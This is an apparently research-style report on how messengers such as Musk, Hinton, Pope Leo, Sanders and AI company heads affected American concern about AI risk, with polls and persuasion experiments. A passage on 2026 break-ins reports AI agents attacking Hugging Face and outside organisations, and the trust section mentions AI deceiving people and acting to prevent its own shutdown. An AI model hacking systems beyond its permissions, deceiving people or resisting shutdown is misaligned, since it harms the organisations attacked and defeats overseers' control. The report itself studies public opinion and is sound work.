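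It also measured trust in how he would act rather than belief in what he says, and the two can affect concern in opposite ways. A young Democrat who thinks Musk is reckless has reason to discount his warnings, but also to fear AI more because he is building it. Musk may therefore raise concern among people who dislike him even if his warnings don't persuade them.

There is no clear sign that Musk's belief in AI risk has turned Democrats against the idea, in a backlash like the one that may have followed Al Gore's film. Such a backlash should have made Democratic politicians wary of the idea. But after the elections of November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Rediff. Musk, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, replied only, "It's a Brave New World". Democrats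 already supported regulation more than Republicans did in Monmouth's 2023 poll, in which 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans wanted a federal agency for AI.

Part of the explanation may be that Musk never made AI risk a party issue. Gore campaigned for climate laws as a Democrat, whereas Musk spent his money on electing Republicans and said comparatively little about AI while campaigning for them, so voters had few occasions to connect AI risk with his party politics. His political spending is also a measure of how high AI ranks among his concerns. He gave 25 times as much to Republican candidates in 2026 as he gave to safety research in 2015, although Trump had just rejected calls for limits on AI. He may have had other reasons to prefer those candidates, but voters could fairly consider this spending when judging how seriously he takes the danger.

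### Questions the evidence cannot settle

Musk's effect on belief is hard to measure, mainly because nobody asked Monmouth's question before he spoke. By spring 2015 the public had already heard from him, from Hawking and from Bill Gates, who said in January that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. Monmouth found 44% worried that spring, but the share could have been 30% a year earlier or already 44%, and no later poll can show which.

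Even a rise between two such polls would not show that Musk was responsible, because Hawking, Bostrom and Musk all gave their warnings within a few months. To separate their effects, researchers could count daily news articles and internet searches about AI as a threat before and after Musk's MIT speech on 24 October 2014, then do the same for Hawking's article in the spring and his BBC interview in December. If searches rose by similar amounts after all three, another famous person could have had the same effect as Musk. If they rose much more after the MIT speech, Musk added something that Hawking did not. Researchers would also need to account for searches about AI in general, which were already growing, and track searches for several months, because a jump that disappears within a week means little.

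Such data could measure attention but not belief. The most promising way to study belief would be a geographical comparison like the one Cardazzi and colleagues made for Magic Johnson. In 2014, Musk had many more followers in some parts of the United States than in others. If worry about AI rose faster in those places than elsewhere, and worry about other technologies did not, he would be the most likely cause. However, his followers were already interested in technology and would have heard more about AI from other people too.

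Musk's effect on institutions can't be measured against a comparison group, because there is only one OpenAI. Without him, Altman might have found another backer, and the first popular chatbot might have reached the public in 2022, 2023 or 2025. The best available evidence is the founders' letters and testimony, much of which became public through Musk's lawsuit. These records can establish who proposed what and who paid, but they may be slanted, because the founders often wrote to persuade one another and the people who testified were trying to win the case.

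## Who has carried the warning since 2023, and what happened to public concern?

Before 2023 the people best known for fearing AI were probably Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom did AI research. Since then, the same warning has come from some of the scientists who invented the technology, heads of the companies that sell it, politicians from both ends of the spectrum, and clergy. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. It was no higher in June 2026, although most of these messengers had spoken by then.

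### Scientists

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He was 75, had worked on neural networks for most of his life, and had played down the danger himself a few years earlier. Eagly and colleagues found that speakers are more persuasive when they take a position their audience doesn't expect, and few people expect an inventor to say, as Hinton did, that part of him regrets his life's work. In 2024 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, which people respect even if they know nothing about neural networks. He has since briefed members of Congress, who pass on cues to millions of voters.

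Critics mostly question Hinton's judgement rather than his motives. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Goldman's test of track records therefore gives a reason to discount the dates Hinton predicts, as it does for Musk's.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was short enough for people who disagreed about remedies to sign, but it committed them to nothing. Readers who distrusted the companies could rely on the professors' signatures, while those who thought professors were out of touch could rely on the signatures of people building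 the systems. The joint list also made it easier for critics to attribute the companies' motives to every signatory.

Famous scientists may not be typical of their field. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers what worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. Another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control, which is close to the existential argument. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. But they asked only for each researcher's top worry, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry more about fraud.

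AI experts as a group are also much less worried than the public. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 15% of the experts surveyed in 2024 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of American adults. Americans therefore haven't simply adopted the average expert's view. They may be listening to the worried minority of experts, or they may have reasons of their own.

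### Politicians and clergy

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing it would be safe and the public strongly supported doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed again. This time the signers also included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

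Bannon and Rice agree on very little, so a shared political interest can hardly explain why both signed. But neither is an expert, and both probably got the argument from the same few scientists, so their agreement is weak evidence that the danger is real. It matters more as an elite cue, because a conservative who hears the warning from Bannon has no reason to reject it as the other side's view. The institute's own warning was expected, because it has campaigned on AI risk for so long, and critics point to its wealthy donors, who have included Musk.

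Pope Leo XIV began speaking about AI as soon as he was elected in May 2025. He told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI was now bringing another. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, and many of them may listen to a pope on moral questions while ignoring politicians and computer scientists. But Leo has talked mainly about human dignity, justice and work, so a Catholic who listens to him could become worried about AI without hearing anything about extinction.

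Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, came closer that month to arguing that AI is an existential risk. In an open letter to Trump, they welcomed powerful AI tools but opposed smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Clergy are hard to accuse of a commercial interest in AI, but critics can object that they know no more about the technology than their congregations do.

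Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator from Vermont, and Bannon were the main speakers at "The Pro-Human Assembly", a forum in Washington in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders complained there that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI. He had also proposed a bill that month to ban artificial superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

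Sanders and Bannon both have political reasons to attack AI companies. Sanders has criticised billionaires in many industries, so he might well oppose those in AI even if the technology were safe. Bannon competes for influence on the right with technology executives who support Trump. Each is most credible to people who already share his dislike of technology executives, but there are many such people in both parties.

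### Employees and chief executives

Employees know the systems first-hand and usually lose something by criticising their employer. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting to confidentiality agreements that kept staff from speaking about risks. Six of them withheld their names. Staff of AI companies published another open letter in July 2026.

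In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. His colleague Evan Hubinger then said AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Coxon's warning is stronger evidence of sincerity because he gave up his job, while Hubinger kept his. Sceptics can argue that people who build AI may overrate its power because that makes their work seem important. Staff at a few companies in one city also tend to know one another, so their opinions are not fully independent.

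On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The Blaze suggests that the staff warnings prompted the essay. That fits the order of events, but Amodei had talked about the danger for years. Chief executives know more than almost anyone about what their systems can do, and they rarely ask for slower progress on their own product. They also have the largest financial stake in how governments and customers respond.

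### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Critics say the companies' warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors will pay for power. Critics also say the companies want rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this second accusation in June 2023 with a comparison to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could then sell alcohol illegally at a high price. Andreessen counted company heads who ask for regulation among the bootleggers.

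In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for control of the industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Some of these critics had interests of their own. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away, which strict safety rules might have prevented.

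Defenders of the company heads reply that these men were warning about AI before they started their companies. Altman wrote about the danger before he co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at Google in 2016, about five years before he founded Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio, who do not run companies that sell AI, give much the same warning.

The companies' lobbying is one way to test the accusation that they want regulation to keep out competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, which is hard to explain if the accusation is true. Anthropic fits the accusation better, because it endorsed a later California law, SB 53, in 2025. But most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it puts little burden on start-ups. A general slowdown would be more useful to Anthropic and OpenAI, since both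 are ahead of most rivals and would probably stay there.

The accusation that the warnings are advertising is harder to test, because someone can sincerely fear a technology and also notice that voicing that fear attracts investors. If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they are not working very well. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities said that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power and to replace workers. Investors and business customers, who provide most of the companies' money, may react differently.

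People who think Amodei would have written his essay whether or not the danger was real may give it no weight, but it gives them no reason to worry less or to discount Hinton, who has different incentives. Some audiences still seem to respond to company heads. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei do. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

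### Concern about AI in daily life

The Pew Research Center has the best series on American opinion. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

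| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The latest survey had a sample of 3,488 and a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so the first row isn't strictly comparable, though its figures are almost identical to those in the second.

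Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey began, and hundreds of millions of people heard of it over the following months. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the Center for AI Safety's statement all came in the same eight months, so the surveys can't show how much each contributed. Concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so people don't seem to have been following party leaders. It also rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. A widely discussed new product could have caused such an even rise, and so could warnings from scientists associated with neither party.

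Concern among all adults then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years, while the superintelligence statement, the pope and many others added their warnings. These warnings may have had no effect on general concern, or something else may have offset it. The question may also miss an effect, because it doesn't mention extinction and someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times.

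Although total concern has been stable since 2023, it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly moved. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when party leaders take different sides, because committed partisans tend to follow politics closely. Trump wants rapid AI development, and several heads of technology companies have supported him. Democrats may be reacting against Trump, as Berinsky argues they reacted against Bush over Iraq, at least as much as they are listening to Sanders or Hinton.

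### Concern about extinction

Questions about extinction show a similar change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives' concern did not rise even though Bannon, Beck and the evangelical leaders were well suited to warn them. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have offset their influence, or most conservatives may not have heard them.

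The intermediate figures suggest that the warnings of 2023 had no lasting effect on the fear that AI will end the human race. YouGov's poll that found 46% of Americans concerned must have been finished by 14 April 2023, when Rethink Priorities (2023) ran a poll partly to replicate it. That was before Hinton and the Center for AI Safety issued their warnings. In late 2024, after eighteen months of warnings from eminent scientists, YouGov surveyed 1,110 adults and found 36% concerned, according to MarketingProfs. Concern might have fallen further without the warnings, and the first poll's figure may have been unusually high because the pause letter was in the news.

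The late 2024 survey also differs from Monmouth's earlier polls, in which people who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried than others. This time 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. They may have become concerned by following the warnings, or people who were already concerned may have read more about AI.

Whether Republicans or Democrats appear more worried depends partly on the question. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March 2026, found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was 58% among Republicans and highest, at 63%, among very conservative voters. At about the same time, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats said yes, compared with 37% of Republicans.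 Many conservatives apparently fear losing control to machines more than they fear extinction, although arguments about AI risk closely link the two.

By September 2026, alarm was common in both parties. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, and The Blaze, a conservative site, broke down the results by 2024 vote. On the right, 61% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% on the left, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain. The Blaze stressed how closely the two sides agreed, but added that public belief in the danger doesn't make it real.

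Other polls in September and October found wider partisan gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

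The Argument surveyed 3,008 voters in May and June 2026 and found that about a quarter thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

### Jobs, data centres and a break-in

Fear of unemployment is probably the strongest rival explanation for the concern that pollsters measure. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup also found that the share who expect AI to cut the number of American jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

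Pew asked the same groups about both jobs and concern in August 2024 and June 2026, which allows a closer comparison. The age figures come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Group | Expects fewer jobs | Change (points) | More concerned than excited | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–29 | 61% to 73% | +12 | 39% to 55% | +16 |
| Age 30–49 | 66% to 74% | +8 | 47% to 51% | +4 |
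| Age 65 and over | 58% to 63% | +5 | 59% to 59% | 0 |
| Age 50–64 | 69% to 72% | +3 | 56% to 47% | −9 |
| Democrats | 58% to 75% | +17 | 46% to 56% | +10 |
| Republicans | 70% to 68% | −2 | 55% to 49% | −6 |

The more a group's fear for jobs grew, the more its concern about AI grew. If the two were unrelated, the four age groups would fall in the same order on both measures only about one time in 24. The parties also fit the pattern. This doesn't prove that fear for jobs came first, because someone who has turned against AI for another reason will probably give gloomier answers about everything, including jobs. Messengers may also have contributed to the fear for jobs. Amodei warned in early 2026 that AI would cause an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market, as Birnbaum notes.

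Data centres are a weaker explanation, because Americans can evidently turn against them without becoming more pessimistic about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, in February–March and in June–July, with 1,241 people answering both. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought AI would have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

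The break-ins of 2026 gave the public a visible event, which earlier warnings about AI had lacked. On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and OpenAI then found that its agents had probably carried it out. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations. People who had heard Hinton describe machines escaping control could now point to an example, although nobody had died.

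None of the best surveys was well timed to measure the effect. Pew finished in June and Annenberg on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. YouGov found on 25–27 July that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. The comparison is rough because the pollsters were different and the wording differed slightly, but it shows no obvious sign of a large increase.

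### Comparing the dates

September 2026 was a natural test of messengers' influence. Within about two weeks, Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Amodei issued their warnings, Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, and Sanders and Bannon held their forum. The Straits Times reported that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

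Most September polls can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, because there was no matching earlier poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The figure is far above YouGov's 36% in late 2024, but much of the difference may come from the wording, because it is much easier to worry that AI "could potentially" threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

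Three pollsters did repeat a question:

| Question | Before | After | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Spread of ChatGPT, pause letter, Hinton, Center for AI Safety statement |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52%, August 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | Pope Leo, superintelligence statement, growing fear for jobs |
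| More harm than good (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | Pope Leo, superintelligence statement, growing fear for jobs |
| More harm than good (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Break-ins, staff letter, Coxon, Amodei |
| Negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Coxon, Amodei, Sanders and Bannon |

Famous warnings do not seem to be the main cause of general concern about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found little change in concern in the summer of 2026, when there were more of these warnings than ever and a real incident to support them. Reuters/Ipsos found a rise of three points after the September warnings, but with samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four. The two large rises in concern came when people were first encountering chatbots and when many more of them began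 to expect job losses.

That counts against a large, quick effect on general opinion. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because none of the three repeated questions mentions extinction. A parent who already expected AI to do more harm than good at school and at work would have answered Quinnipiac the same way in March and September, even if Coxon had convinced her in between that AI might also kill her children. To detect that change, a pollster would need to have asked about extinction in the same words in June, August and October. Those dates would separate the effect of the break-ins from that of the September warnings, although people may have taken Amodei seriously in September because of what OpenAI's agents did in July.

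## Whom do people trust on AI, and do trusted messengers change their minds?

Pollsters have often asked people whom they trust on AI. University researchers usually do well in these polls, and the heads of AI companies do badly. Far fewer researchers have tested whether a warning about extinction persuades people more when it comes from someone they trust. No published trial seems to have kept the words of such a warning the same and changed only the name on it.

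### Which sources people name

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, a polling firm asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists university AI researchers, international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists as the most trusted. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which published the survey, reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies, while AI companies and their leaders ranked much lower. The 69% combines several answers, so no single source had that much support.

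One in five people trusted nobody on AI. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, 29% among conservatives and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. The last figure fits poorly with the idea that people worry because a trusted expert has told them to. Some of the most worried people may worry because they distrust everyone involved, which would match Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding that people who trust the managers of a hazard worry less about it.

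The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the survey may have favoured its view. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks". The trust question comes last in the published results. If respondents answered the questions in that order, the description could have made companies look worse and independent researchers look better.

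An older academic survey supports the same conclusion, though. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked a sample of 2,000 Americans, matched to the population, whom they trusted to build AI. University researchers came first with 50% and the US military second with 49%, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). But people can trust an organisation such as the military to build AI without wanting its opinion on whether AI is safe.

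Americans mostly don't hear about AI from the people they trust on it. Bryson Gillette found that Americans get their information mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Someone who trusts a professor's judgement will usually hear only the part that a reporter or a stranger online chose to pass on.

Trust also varied with how much people knew. Those who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted nonprofit researchers. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But test takers were marked correct for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe both have more reason to fear extinction, so the test partly measured worry about AI, and knowledge may explain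 less of the gap than it seems to.

### Why people consult a profession they distrust

AI scientists as a group have a worse reputation than the Future of Life Institute's survey suggests. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked members of a national panel to rate AI scientists, scientists in general and climate scientists on 13 statements. Ratings run from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. About 1,500 to 1,700 people answered each time.

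| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

People rated AI scientists only 0.26 points below other scientists for competence but 0.59 points below for trustworthiness. They thought AI scientists' mistakes were about as likely to come to light as climate scientists'. The lowest score was for unintended consequences. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar worry in October 2025, when 69.5% of 2,519 adults expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

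People who rate AI scientists poorly because their work might have unintended effects therefore already believe a mild version of Geoffrey Hinton's warning. They have good reason to doubt an AI scientist who reassures them, but much less reason to doubt one who says the work is dangerous.

A profession can be people's first choice for advice and still get poor ratings, because it only has to be rated higher than the other options listed. Suppose Dana would rate her doctor 4.5 out of 5 for trustworthiness, AI scientists 3, company heads 2 and politicians 1.5. If a survey asks whom she would trust most on AI safety and lists only the last three, she picks AI scientists, even though she gives them a mediocre score.

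The two surveys may also have made people think of different scientists. The Future of Life Institute's list separated university researchers from company engineers. "AI scientists" could mean either, and someone who reads mostly about OpenAI and Google may picture those companies' employees. A pollster could find out how much this matters by asking the same people to rate university and company AI scientists separately.

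Political views made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. In 2025 ideology explained about 2% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists in 2023. Dror Walter, who led the study, said AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet" (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*). Eom and colleagues found a similarly small divide over AI's risks in October 2025, when 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. At that time, an AI scientist could speak to both parties in a way a climate scientist could not. Pew has since found Democrats and Republicans moving apart on AI, so this advantage may already be smaller.

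### People like me, and people who run AI companies

Richard Edelman (2025), in *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom*, reports that people were on average twice as likely to trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI as to trust a chief executive or a government leader. His public relations firm polled people in Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Edelman uses the finding to advise employers who want their staff to use AI, and two-thirds or more of respondents in Germany, Britain and the United States suspected that business leaders would not be fully honest about AI's effect on employment. Respondents may therefore have been thinking more about jobs than about extinction.

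His comparison leaves out scientists. Edelman's general survey, *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), includes them, though its question was not about AI. Among people who are reluctant to trust anyone different from themselves, 74% trusted scientists, 70% teachers, 61% neighbours, 48% chief executives, 48% journalists and 43% government leaders. The teacher on Dana's street belongs to two of the more trusted groups, teachers and neighbours.

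AI executives are unpopular in every poll that names them. The CNBC and Generation Lab survey of young Americans found similar distrust of Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg, and the most distrust of Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir. Financial Express reports that 81% did not trust him to act responsibly on AI. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings, the share of people who view someone favourably minus the share who view them unfavourably, among 1,566 registered voters of all ages in May 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had a net rating of −3, Dario Amodei −33, Sam Altman −51 and Mark Zuckerberg −66.

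Amodei did worse than Altman in the CNBC survey but clearly better among voters. One likely reason is that the voters' net ratings count people who have never heard of Amodei as neither positive nor negative, which pulls his score towards zero. The CNBC survey apparently had no option for such people. The voters were also older on average.

The companies fare little better than their leaders. When the same voters chose which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% named none or were unsure, and Google came first with only 10%. In Britain, 59% of people view AI companies unfavourably, a worse result than for arms manufacturers. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 34% of people who use AI every day view the companies unfavourably, compared with 76% of people who never use it. Using AI may make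 people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

Distrusting the companies doesn't lead people to trust a regulator instead. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 40% of the young Americans wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI and 36% preferred an independent expert body. But 83% of the voters Veleonis describes did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

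Polls about trust in AI leaders measure different things. CNBC's question was about acting responsibly, and Edelman's was about telling the truth. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans the broadest question, which was how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies are in general. None of these questions covers whether people would believe such a leader who said that AI might kill everyone. Someone could think Altman is reckless and believe him about the danger for that reason, much as a smoker might believe a tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes kill.

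### What people say after they read or watch a warning

Experiments can show whether people act on the trust they report. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has run two studies of news items about extinction by AI. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults and gave each person one of ten articles or videos. Before and after seeing it, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, and the mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

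In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the study with 350 Americans, assigning 50 to each of seven items. This time it also asked whether people trusted the outlet and how concerned they were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Rise in mean estimate (points) | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | over 80% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | over 80% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | over 80% | 9 | 1.3 |
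| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 80% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | over 80% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | 62% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 55% | about 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that warnings work better when they come from a reputable outlet. Both Fox News items raised concern less than the other five items did, which supports this. However, the Fox News video raised the estimates about as much as *The Economist* did, so the results for the estimates don't support it.

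The two *Time* pieces are the most useful comparison, because the outlet is the same. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the mean estimate by 11 points, and Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by 4. That gap is as large as any between outlets. It could come from the authors or the arguments, or from chance, since each figure rests on 50 people. Yudkowsky's essay was also far more alarming, predicting that everyone on earth would die. (Barten founded the Observatory, so one of the seven items was by the head of the organisation that tested them.)

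The items differed in outlet, author, argument and length. The Observatory found that longer articles raised awareness more, and trusted outlets might also print longer articles. *The Economist* could therefore have done well because of its name, the length of its articles or the quality of its reasoning.

Neither study had a control group, which is a more serious problem. Someone who has just read about AI will naturally think of it when a researcher asks for three threats to humanity, and may guess which answer the researcher wants. A comparison group that read about asteroids and then answered the same questions would have shown how much people's answers change without reading about AI. The Observatory also counted only the participants who moved AI up their lists, without subtracting those who moved it down. It did not contact anyone again, so the changes may have been brief.

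People's answers before they read an article are more informative, because the article had not yet influenced them. The share who listed AI without prompting rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. That is an increase of 78%, not the 178% given in the Observatory's summary, which is the later figure as a percentage of the earlier one. Part of the increase may come from a change in the sample, since the first study included Dutch people and the second did not. By April, ChatGPT had become famous and the pause letter had been in the news for weeks, but nearly nine in ten people still did not list AI.

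Readers of the first study disagreed about how much a famous name had helped. One thought that a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking had done especially well because people saw him as a genius rather than a political figure like Musk. Another pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects and that both items mentioned Musk. This reader added that most of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very well. We can't tell from the study who was right, because it didn't test the same message from both Hawking and Barrat.

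### Trials with a comparison group

A master's student at Oxford ran an experiment with a control group. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles on AI risk or nothing. All three articles said that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one focused on promising work to reduce it, and one began with the danger and ended with hope.

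The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found it less credible than the hopeful article, which seemed to cancel some of its effect. Support for regulation rose in all three groups and was highest after the hopeful article, though the difference between the articles could be due to chance. People seemed to support regulation partly because they believed it would work, and fear alone gives them no reason to believe that.

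The student measured the credibility of the message, not of a speaker, and did not assign it at random. Readers who already feared AI could have found the frightening article more credible for that reason. She used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the text may also explain the differences. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest trials, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They showed participants five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms such as bias and job losses, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*.

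Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, a concern critics have raised. After reading about extinction, people still worried more about present harms. But the trials measured ratings straight after people read a few headlines, so they provide little evidence about how legislators or newspapers divide their time.

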